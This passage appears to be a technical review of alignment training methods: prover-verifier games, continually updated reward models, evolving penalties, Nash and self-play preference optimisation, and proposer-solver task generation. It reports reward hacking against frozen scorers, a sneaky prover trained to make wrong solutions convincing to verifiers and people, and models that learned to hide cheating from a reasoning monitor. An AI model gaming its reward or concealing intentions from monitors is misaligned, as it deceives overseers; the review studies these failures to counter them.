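Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier was usually far smaller than the prover. The researchers split the problems in half so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same problem. Each round of training had two phases.

Each verifier phase restarts the verifier from its original weights. The verifier trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the untrained prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. For each pair of one right and one wrong solution, training maximises log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)), where V is the verifier's score. This is the usual way to train a reward model, except that the better solution is the one that matches the answer key.

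In the prover phase, the verifier is frozen and the prover restarts from its original weights. The prover receives one of its two roles at random for each problem and trains with PPO and a small KL penalty. Within a round, the sneaky prover can hack the verifier as an ordinary policy hacks a frozen reward model. In the main runs, the researchers waited for this to happen and stopped the round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions had become as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones. They then added those wrong solutions to the next verifier's training data, which is the only thing that changes between rounds.

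The reward that worked best departs from the theory. It subtracts the batch average from the verifier's scores and gives −1 to any solution that isn't above average. A solution above the average gets the difference as a positive reward if it fits its role and as a negative reward if it doesn't. For example, if four solutions to a problem score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.5. The first solution gets 1.5 or −1.5 depending on whether it fits its role, the second gets 0.5 or −0.5, and the other two get −1.

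| Verifier's score | Margin | Final answer | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | Wrong | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Right | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1.5 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is right but still gets −1 in the helpful role, so the prover has to learn to convince the verifier as well as to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gives the verifier's score to solutions that fit their role and −2 to all others, but training went worse. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about correctness.

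### Verifiers, attackers and human readers

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions. This could have been a side effect of sharing weights with the helpful prover, so the researchers also trained separate attackers with three different rewards. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attacker found an exploit within 8,000 steps after the initial round. When the verifier had a thousandth, two of the three attackers kept finding exploits until round 4.

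The method failed at both ends of the size range. With a verifier at a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover performed well, but its solutions were still hard to read and the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a tiny verifier may be unable to check the work at all, while a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They also say that poor training settings could have caused the failures. The failure with the tiny verifier is more worrying for oversight, because people supervising a far more capable model would also be much weaker than the model they check.

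People did benefit from the training. By the last round, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's, although the prover now solved far more problems. They also needed less time than in earlier rounds. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose mistakes had become fewer and subtler. This last finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The two effects plausibly go together, because if a small model's judgment resembles a hurried person's, a prover that learns to convince the model also learns to convince the person, whether its solution is right or wrong.

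The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained on the answer key alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give accuracies of about 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model. This gap may overstate the tax, since developers could instead stop the answer-key training while its solutions are still readable, which would also lower accuracy somewhat.

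One control experiment helps separate the effect of the sneaky role from that of retraining the verifier. Its prover had no roles and earned reward only for the verifier's score, as in RLHF. The verifier was still retrained each round on the prover's right and wrong solutions. Hacking generally took longer to appear in later rounds, so retraining with an answer key makes a scorer more robust even without a sneaky role. But people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions. This might suggest that the two roles made solutions easier to check, but this human test, too, was a possibly flawed pilot.

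### Separating the solution from the explanation

In the original method, one model finds the answer and explains it clearly in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could do the explaining, and Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a solver on the answer key and freeze it. A translator then rewrites the solver's work into a form the verifier can check. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue for a different one. As before, they retrain the verifier each round on translations from all rounds so far, using labels from the answer key.

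The solver, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, answered 57.0% of test problems correctly. After translation the figure was 56.9%, so almost no accuracy was lost. Kim and Lee's own version of the original method reached only 22.3%, but this comparison exaggerates the advantage because their baseline couldn't reason before writing its proof. They acknowledge that this may explain much of the baseline's loss in accuracy. Translations generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, so it is unknown whether a hurried reader could check them better.

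Another drawback is that the translator's explanation doesn't have to match how the solver reached its answer. This matters less in mathematics, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how someone found it. But if a model advises a person to leave a job, a justification written afterwards could leave out whatever actually produced the advice, and a reader who checked the justification would miss it.

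### Updating the reward model at every step

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) retrains the scorer much more often. Its starting point was a weakness in Math-Verify, a program that extracts a final answer and compares it to the key. On a benchmark of labelled responses, Math-Verify accepted 360, of which 345 (96%) were correct. But it accepted only 63% of the 549 correct responses, because it couldn't parse answers in unexpected formats. Its rejections are therefore much less reliable than its acceptances. A reward model handles unexpected formats better but is easier to hack.

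Cooper uses the answer-checking program Math-Verify to keep its reward model accurate. In each step, the policy writes 16 responses per problem. A 1.5-billion-parameter reward model scores each response against the problem and the reference answer, and Cooper uses the scores for an ordinary GRPO update. It then picks a response that Math-Verify accepts and has an assistant model rewrite it to end in a wrong answer, which Math-Verify must reject. Finally, it updates the reward model to widen the gap between the two responses' scores, by minimising −log σ(R(right) − R(wrong)). If it can't build a valid pair for a problem, it skips the reward-model update for that problem.

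Hong and colleagues compared this with two fixed scorers, on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints 38.91% for the frozen reward model with Qwen, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.)

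The policy began exploiting the frozen reward model at around step 120. Its training reward jumped to nearly 1, while its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%. With Cooper, which updates the reward model during training, the reward stayed near 0.5 and MATH500 accuracy kept rising. These updates made the difference between a collapse and a modest gain, yet the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout training. As in the experiments with frozen judges, accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to exploitability.

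The updates worked, which is a little surprising because the reward model never trained on the exploits. Its wrong examples were altered copies of right ones. The updates may have worked because both examples in a pair have the policy's current style, so the reward model can't tell them apart by style and has to rely on the answer.

Updating the reward model works far better than keeping it frozen, but only half a point better than using Math-Verify alone, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer who has the program and the reference answers could therefore do without a reward model. Cooper would be more useful where a program recognises only some of the good answers, and Hong and colleagues suggest extending it to such cases. For the unsound business plan, a program might be able to check whether a response mentions the three years without income, but not whether it is needlessly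 harsh.

### Writing new penalties during training

Counselling has no answer key, and neither does fiction. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried both with a method called Dynalize. It leaves the reward model frozen and changes what the training subtracts from its score:

r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that response y triggers)

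Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for flaws in the responses that the reward model prefers and writes at most one new penalty, which must describe a pattern found in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every response against the full list of penalties. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled responses triggers it. For example, if a reply scores 1.2 with a stock opening and 1.0 without it, a penalty that lowers the 1.2 to 0.7 means the policy now scores higher by dropping the opening.

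The reward model for counselling had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the one for fiction from people's choices between stories. Both policies had 35 billion parameters and trained for 200 steps, and language models graded the results on separate benchmarks.

| | Counselling (1 to 6), best point | Counselling, last step | Fiction (0 to 100), best point | Fiction, last step |
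|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In one test conversation, a person worried about a grandfather's health says that prayer is all they can do. The policy trained with penalties asks what they pray about, while the one trained without them recites the person's troubles back to them and ends by asking whether they want to talk about something else or carry on.

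An alternative is to retrain the reward model on the flaws, which Baldo and colleagues tested for counselling. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000, each with one response that triggered a penalty and one that triggered none. They then froze the new reward model and trained a fresh policy against it, but the policy hacked this one too, mostly in new ways. Retraining once and freezing again closes only the known loopholes, whereas Cooper kept updating its reward model. Preferred responses in the new pairs also needed a high score from the old reward model, so any flaw that the penalties had missed could pass into the new one.

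Dynalize can only penalise a flaw that has already appeared, and it must do so before the flaw spreads to all 16 responses to a prompt, because under GRPO a penalty shared by every response cancels out. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and marked the benchmarks, which could favour the method. Two other language models also marked the counselling conversations and found gains at least as large, but only GLM 5.2 marked the fiction.

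### When the labels come from inside the loop

Large projects, as well as small experiments, now train a verifier along with the model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that writes mathematical proofs and checks them. Training alternates between improving the verification and using it to improve the proofs. An extra check, which DeepSeek calls meta-verification, makes the verifier invent fewer faults. As the proofs become harder to verify, DeepSeek uses more computation to check them and turns the results into labels that improve the verifier without human annotation. DeepSeek reports strong results on competition mathematics and describes the process as a sustainable cycle in which each part improves the other.

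The labels in this cycle are only as good as the checking that produces them. More computation can expose many mistakes, but if the verifier misses a mistake however much computation it uses, that step will be labeled correct. Checking whether the faults it reports are real doesn't by itself reveal the ones it missed.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues raise the general objection that a policy and a scorer that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. This can happen because retraining reduces the difference between the scorer's scores and the labels, but not the difference between the labels and the truth.

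In the business plan example, the optimal policy flattered 96% of the time at β = 0.05. Suppose developers retrain the scorer on labels from a language model that also scores flattery above honesty, but by less, giving the flattering answer 0.8 and the honest one 0.5. Flattery falls to 29%. Further retraining changes nothing because the scorer already matches its labels, so training would appear to have succeeded by all the usual signs.

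Adding an adversary doesn't solve this problem by itself. The survey describes methods that train the reward model and the policy as opponents, and Wang and colleagues list competition among the ways to keep the two from converging on a shared error. But a sneaky prover's solution is useful for training only if someone knows it is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues had an answer key to check this. Without one, the only evidence that a solution is wrong would be the prover's instruction to get it wrong, and the solver in the debate experiments of Kenton and colleagues learned to ignore such an instruction.

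Human labels can provide the outside check where there is no answer key. The survey cites URPO, which combines the policy and the reward model in one system, as evidence that a model's own judgments often aren't enough to train a reliable evaluator without human preference data. It also cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which refreshing the reward model reduced over-optimisation only with particular choices about how to update it and which data to carry over.

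Adding a monitor to the reward carries a different risk, which is that the model may learn to evade the monitor. In experiments by Baker and colleagues, which the survey recounts, a monitor that read a coding model's private reasoning was good at catching reward hacking. When the monitor's verdicts became part of the training reward, models learned to keep cheating without revealing their intentions in the reasoning. With Dynalize, a drop in triggered penalties could mean that the flaws have gone or that they now take a form the checking model doesn't recognise. The better benchmark scores favour the first explanation, though those scores rely on the judgements of other language models.

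Kirchner and colleagues can offer only possibilities for questions of value, which have no answer keys. A model might carry over habits of clear explanation from subjects that do have them. A verifier might also learn from signals that need no labels, such as whether a model's answers are consistent or convincing. But these signals may not penalize a policy that always flatters, because its answers are consistent and may be very convincing.

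Dynalize comes closest of these methods to a real test, and its penalties show how value judgments enter the scoring. One penalty applies when a counsellor qualifies an observation with words such as "tell me if this misses the mark", because this makes the reply less direct and confident. The phrase is an empty habit if the policy has learned to add it everywhere, but when the counsellor really is unsure, it is honest and penalizing it teaches false confidence. GLM 5.2 made the decision to penalize it, which was not based on a psychologist's label.

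Asking experts to make such decisions would help only up to a point. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists rated language models' replies using a shared, calibrated rubric and still agreed poorly. Developers could have people label a sample of recent replies, and keep it out of all training, to check whether the scorer was moving away from human judgment as a whole. But where the psychiatrists disagree, the sample can't show whose ratings the scorer should match.

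## Self-play over preferences and conflicting values

A reward model has to give each response a single number, even when people disagree about which response is better. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the standard method treats the people who compare responses as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion. If the disagreements are real, fitting a reward model is more like holding an election under a voting rule that the developers have usually not thought about.

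### What a single score loses

Suppose a user finds out that a friend is having an affair and asks whether to tell the friend's partner. Response A advises telling the partner, B advises keeping the secret, and C advises pressing the friend to confess. When people compare these responses in pairs, they prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70%, and C to A 60%. These preferences are called non-transitive because they form a cycle. As *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains for a similar case, no reward function can reproduce them, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

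Majority preferences can form a circle even if every individual is consistent. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. A consistent person can agree with at most two of these three majorities, so if everyone were consistent, the three percentages could add up to at most 200. The percentages above add up to 210, which is slightly too high, so at least 10% of people must have circular preferences themselves. If exactly 10% do, the rest are the 40% of all people who rank the responses A, B, C, the 20% who rank them B, C, A and the 30% who rank them C, A, B.

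Most reward models follow the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that response y beats response y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)). With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit matches each response's average win rate, which is 60% for A and 45% for both B and C. This gives A a reward of 0.41 and the other two a reward of 0.

| Comparison | What people choose | What the fitted model predicts |
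|---|---|---|
| A against B | A, 80% | A, 60% |
| B against C | B, 70% | Even |
| A against C | C, 60% | A, 60% |

The model gets the last comparison wrong. If the reference model gives each response a third of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives A about 97% of the time. Maximising reward therefore leads to a policy that nearly always advises telling the partner, although most people prefer C to that advice.

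A response's average win rate against the other candidates is its Borda score, named after a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues prove that an unrestricted Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data always ranks responses by this score. The ranking therefore depends on which other candidates are in the data. If the comparisons include three paraphrases of C instead of one, B's average rises to 57.5% and A's falls to 50%, so B comes first even though no one's preferences have changed. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Some developers also replace each split vote with the majority's choice before fitting the model. With only A, B and C, each response would then have one win and one loss, and all three would get the same reward.

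### The equilibrium of the preference game

Instead of scoring responses one at a time, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model to estimate how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer one response to another. They then look for the policy

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response from π beats one from π′. Two players who both use this policy are at a Nash equilibrium.

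In the example, the equilibrium policy gives A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. To check this, one can work out how often each response would beat that mixture:

| Rival's response | Against A (1/3) | Against B (1/6) | Against C (1/2) | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

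A rival that mixes the three responses wins at an average of these rates, which is also 50%, so no rival beats the policy more than half the time. The policy chooses each response with probability proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the largest share because A's margin over B is the largest, at 30 points. The shares of A and B are proportional to the other margins, 20 and 10 points respectively.

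Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, call this policy a maximal lottery. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) lists several of its advantages, including a strong form of resistance to clones. For example, three paraphrases of C would share C's half of the probability and leave A and B unchanged. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) adds that the method still finds the maximal lottery if people with no preference choose at random.

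The equilibrium can also be less sensitive to small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of nearly equal size whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, a reward-maximising policy always gives the first response, and if it is slightly larger, the policy always gives the second. In both cases, the equilibrium gives each response with a probability close to one third.

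The equilibrium is not always this stable. Suppose that C's win rate against A falls from 60% to 50.1%. The equilibrium then gives C about 60% of the time and A about 40%. If one person in 500 switches from C to A, C's win rate falls to 49.9%, A beats both other responses, and the equilibrium gives A every time.

### How training searches for the equilibrium

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, is a relatively simple way to search for this equilibrium. In their experiments, each round has four steps:

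1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt.
2. A preference model called PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters, compares every response with the others and estimates its average win rate.
3. The algorithm keeps the responses with the best and worst scores for each prompt.
4. Training raises the probability of responses that win more than half the time and lowers the probability of those that win less. The resulting policy writes the responses for the next round.

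The ideal update behind these steps is

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t | x))

where η sets the size of the step. It looks like the formula for the optimal policy in ordinary RLHF, with two changes: the reward is the response's win rate against the current policy, and the reference model is that same policy. The target therefore moves even though the preference model doesn't.

In the example, if the three responses start with equal probability, A gains at first because it has the highest average win rate. Once A is more than twice as common as B, C wins more than half of its comparisons and starts to gain as well. When C becomes more than 1.5 times as common as A, B gains, which eventually lets A gain again. The policy can keep circling the equilibrium without settling.

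Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the equilibrium, with an error proportional to 1/√T after T rounds, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. To use that average, a developer would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each answer. In practice, people use the last version, which the proof does not cover.

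### Making the last policy converge

Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, has the policy compete against a blend of itself and the initial model, with a KL penalty on both players that damps the circling. They prove that the last policy converges, at least in the simple case where the algorithm can set each response's probability separately. However, it converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, not the original game. In the example, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and an initial model that gives each response a third of the time, this equilibrium is 43.8% A, 19.6% B and 36.6% C, and A beats this mix 52% of the time.

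Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO), remove this bias by resetting the reference. They solve the penalised game, make its solution the new reference model, and solve the game again. They prove that each solution is closer to the original game's equilibrium than the last. In practice, it is hard to tell when a policy has reached the equilibrium, so the algorithm replaces both the reference and the opponent with the current policy after a set number of updates.

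RSPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, keeps the penalty even though it slightly changes the equilibrium. It adds the penalty to SPPO's loss, and the last policy provably converges for a range of penalties besides the usual KL divergence. One option is forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, and so penalises the policy for dropping responses that the reference model gives.

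### What these methods achieved

The main comparisons use AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4-Turbo's own answers. The win rates below are corrected for length because the judge tends to favour longer answers. All four methods started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 17.1%, and used PairRM as the preference model.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
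|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, repeated on new responses | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| IPO, a related method | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| RSPO (forward and reverse KL) | 23.2% | 27.9% | 35.4% |

With Llama-3-8B, SPPO raised the score from 22.9% to 38.8%, and RSPO reached 43.7%. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, RSPO beat SPPO by only about one point. The best penalty also differed between models, so part of RSPO's advantage comes from tuning.

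These results don't show that self-play is necessary for a high score. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, SimPO, which doesn't use self-play, scored 32.1% with the same Mistral model, higher than SPPO but lower than RSPO.

MPO's safety experiment compares versions with and without self-play more directly. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on prompts about harmful requests and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the starting model. The trained model won 51.8% of the comparisons after the first round and 79.5% after the third. A version without self-play, trained on the same number of prompts, won 30.1% and tied 54.2%. Wang, Ma and colleagues conclude that a policy can overfit to a fixed opponent, much as it can overfit to a reward model. But MPO replaces the opponent and the reference model at the same time, and resetting the reference loosens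 the KL penalty. Keeping the reference fixed made MPO much worse in a separate test, so resetting it may account for part of the difference.

Four rounds of MPO raised a Llama-3-8B model's average score on a set of general ability tests from 33.2 to only 34.0. More importantly for questions of value, none of these experiments tested whether a policy represented a divided population well, even though the theory is about disagreement between people. The benchmarks mostly measure how often one AI judge prefers the model's answers.

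### The preference model can still be wrong

These methods handle inconsistent preferences, but the preference model is usually frozen, so the policy can still exploit its errors, as with any frozen scorer. If the preference model wrongly ranks flattery above an honest answer 60% of the time, the equilibrium without a penalty is to flatter every time.

Munos and colleagues argue that preference models depend less on their training data than reward models do. As the paraphrases of C showed, a reward model's scores depend on the mixture of responses in the data. The probability that one response beats another doesn't depend on that mixture. But this argument assumes unlimited data. A preference model trained on a limited number of comparisons may still be inaccurate for responses unlike those in its training data.

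Wu and colleagues believe that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards longer text in their experiments. IPO's third-round policy beat SPPO's when PairRM was the judge, but it did much worse on AlpacaEval, and its answers had grown from about 1,700 characters to 2,760. SPPO's answers also grew, but only to 2,163.

They saw no sign that SPPO itself had over-optimised, since choosing the best of 16 responses with PairRM still raised its AlpacaEval score. Tang and colleagues ran SPPO for longer and found its performance declined after the third round, which was also the best round in a nine-round replication. They suspect over-optimisation, and the better results with a penalty support this. Their penalty also made responses more varied, whereas SPPO's responses became slightly less varied with each round.

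Errors in the preference model can also create circular preferences that people don't have. Nothing in PairRM forces its comparisons to be consistent, so it can rank A over B, B over C and C over A. Such a circle may reflect a real disagreement among people or an error in the model, and an equilibrium mixture treats both cases the same way. To tell them apart, developers would have to ask people to make the same comparisons.

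### Human answers in place of a preference model

SPIN, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses human-written answers instead of a preference model. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, in each round the previous version of the model answers the prompts, and training treats the human answer as the winner and the model's answer as the loser. The new version learns from these pairs with a DPO loss and becomes the opponent in the next round.

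SPIN resembles adversarial imitation learning, where a discriminator learns to distinguish a person's behaviour from a model's and the model learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for a person's. DPO gives each response an implicit score proportional to log(π_new(y | x)/π_old(y | x)). Training raises this score on human answers relative to the old model's answers, so the score acts as the discriminator. The same update makes the new policy more likely to write like a person. If the old model's answers had the same distribution as the human ones, no score could separate them and training would not change the model further.

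The target is therefore fixed even though the opponent changes every round, so a response can't do well just by appealing to a flawed judge. But the policy can't become better than the human answers, and it would learn any flattery they contain. If training worked perfectly, SPIN would reproduce the proportions in the data on a divided question. If 40% of the people who wrote answers advised telling the partner, the policy would give that advice 40% of the time, whatever readers thought of it.

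### Is a lottery a fair answer?

Mixing responses may be harmless in matters of taste, such as whether a story should have a happy ending. But in the case of the affair, two users in the same situation could get opposite advice by chance, and one user who asked twice could get both. A defender of lotteries might reply that chance is a fair way to choose between claims of similar strength, and that a policy that always gives A permanently settles the dispute in one side's favor. This reply is stronger for a decision about how to treat many people than for advice that one person will act on.

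The equilibrium probabilities are also hard to defend as fair shares. In the population described above, 40% rank A first and 30% rank C first, yet the equilibrium gives C half the time and A only a third. The equilibrium depends on margins between pairs of responses, which do not measure how many people support each one. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes population-proportional alignment as an alternative to both reward maximisation and Nash learning.

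A more basic objection is that, according to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), if one response beats every other in pairwise votes, the equilibrium gives only that response instead of a mix. A 51% majority on a two-sided question therefore decides every answer. Ordinary RLHF would give the minority's response about 40% of the time, assuming β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both responses equally often.

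The equilibrium also sometimes rejects a good compromise. Suppose 51% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z and 49% rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of the others 51 to 49, so the equilibrium always gives X, which almost half the population likes least. A Bradley-Terry model ranks Y first, and everyone likes Y best or second best. Supporters of majority rule can reply that most people would still choose X over Y if asked directly. Halpern and colleagues also mention the classic complaint that Borda scores favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

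Pairwise comparisons can't settle this argument because they don't record how strongly people feel. The 51% may hardly care while the 49% find X deeply offensive. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has optimal guarantees for welfare, meaning how well off people are overall. Such a guarantee limits how badly a method can do with incomplete information, but it doesn't ensure a good result in a particular dispute or make the majority right about what is honest or kind.

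Another option is to show the user several responses. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that some policy with k outputs can satisfy users at a rate of k/(k + 1), so four suitably chosen responses would reach 80%. Sampling an equilibrium policy several times does not always achieve this rate. On the question with a 51% majority, four samples would be versions of the same answer. Showing several responses leaves the decision to the user, which seems reasonable for the affair but helps less if the advice affects people who have no say.

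### Training a model to negotiate

A model could try to find a response that both sides accept, rather than choosing between fixed responses. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this by having it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself. They used Gemini 3 Pro to write 1,100 dilemmas, including one about a friend's affair, and 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as a strict rule-follower and someone who prefers to improvise.

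In each episode, the trainable policy takes one persona and the frozen copy takes the other. They have up to seven rounds of dialogue to agree on a specific plan, and GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have done so. The policy then writes a final answer explaining the agreement, and GPT-4o-mini scores that answer from 0 to 5. A failed negotiation scores 0. For each dilemma, the researchers run eight negotiations and apply GRPO to the dialogue but not to the final answer, because they want the model to get better at negotiating rather than summarising. The frozen copy always has the policy's current weights, so it changes as training goes on.

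The game between the two players is not zero-sum. The score measures "Collective Agency", an objective the team proposed earlier that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. It does not directly measure how well the outcome serves either persona. A policy could therefore earn a high reward by giving in quickly, provided the final answer did well on these four qualities.

During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The lowest score in each group of eight rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the highest was already approaching 5 by the middle of training, so the main gain was in consistency. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement might mean premature compromise.

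The researchers then compared the model with the original Qwen model and with a single-agent version trained for the same objective without negotiation. GPT-5.2 judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and the researchers counted only the cases where it chose the same answer both times.

| Comparison (win rate of the first model) | Conflict resolution | Collective Agency, conflict questions | Collective Agency, open-ended questions |
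|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent against original | 41.8% | 58.0% | 68.7% |
| Negotiation against original | 63.0% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Negotiation against single-agent | 72.8% | 51.4% | 40.4% |

Single-agent training made the model worse at resolving conflicts than it was before training, while negotiation training made it better. But the single-agent model had trained on open-ended questions, and the negotiating model on dilemmas similar to those in the conflict test. Each did better, relative to the other, on the kind of question it had practised, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the negotiation itself helped. A single model trained on the same dilemmas, with both personas in its prompt, would be a better control. Anantaprayoon and colleagues say they have not separated the effects of the dilemmas, the personas and the dialogue.

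The results also depend on AI judges at every stage, with no human evaluation. GPT-5.2 took no part in training, but it may share some of GPT-4o-mini's blind spots. In one example, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The negotiating model advises guiding the client to confess voluntarily and claims that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", which is false if the client refuses. The judge preferred this answer to the original model's, which it criticised for overpromising exoneration and leaving too much to the client.

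## One model sets tasks for another

The preference games and the negotiation experiment took their prompts from lists prepared in advance. Another form of self-play has a model write the prompts as well. One role, the proposer, writes questions or problems, and a second role, the solver, answers them. The proposer usually earns reward for tasks that the solver can learn from. (If it earns reward for drawing out harmful answers instead, it is an attacker.)

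### Neither trivial nor hopeless

Under GRPO, a solver learns nothing from a task that it always gets right or always gets wrong, because all its answers score the same. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewarding the proposer only when the solver fails pushes it towards unsolvable noise, and rewarding it only when the solver succeeds encourages trivial tasks.

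*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical reward for the proposer, which sets tasks for the solver. The solver attempts each task several times, and s is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The proposer gets 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise.

| Solver's success rate | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

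This formula gives the highest reward to a task that the solver gets right only once, although Zhao and colleagues say that tasks of moderate difficulty are rewarded most. The expected reward peaks at a more moderate difficulty, because the solver usually fails every attempt at a very hard task, and the reward is then zero. With eight attempts and a true success rate of p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%.

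In Absolute Zero, a single model writes short programs and answers questions about them, such as what a program will output for a given input. Running the program gives the correct answer, so the method needs no human-written problems or answer key. Two models with 7 billion parameters each improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics after training only on programming tasks they set themselves.

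A solver could fail half the time on puzzles that nobody cares about, so its success rate doesn't measure whether a task teaches something useful. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore rewards the proposer when training on its task would move the solver's weights in nearly the same direction as training on a set of reference problems. The reference problems in the paper's coding experiments come with correct solutions. To train a model to be honest this way, developers would need reference cases with answers that people already accept.

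### Evolving prompts for alignment

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to alignment early on with a method called eva. Eva measures a prompt's difficulty by the solver's regret, which is the difference between the scores that a reward model would give the best possible policy and the solver. The proposer, called the creator, looks for prompts with high regret, and the solver learns to reduce it. This is a minimax-regret game, in which the solver tries to keep its worst-case regret as small as possible. Prompts that are too hard for any policy have low regret because even the best policy scores badly on them.

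Nobody knows the best possible policy, so eva samples several responses to each prompt and estimates regret as the gap between the highest and lowest scores. (One version uses the gap between the highest score and the average.) Suppose the scores range from 0.1 to 0.2 on one prompt, from 0.8 to 0.9 on another and from 0.2 to 0.8 on a third. The gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, so eva picks the third prompt 75% of the time. A language model then writes variants of the chosen prompts. The creator adapts through this selection and rewriting, while training updates only the solver's weights.

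Ye and colleagues first trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on 10,000 mostly human-written prompts. They then trained it a second time, either on eva's prompts or on new human-written ones. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, where the original model scored 41.3%.

| Training method | First round, fixed prompts | Second round, eva prompts | Second round, new human prompts |
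|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| SPPO | 55.7% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| SimPO | 52.3% | 60.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 54.8% | 60.3% | 57.2% |

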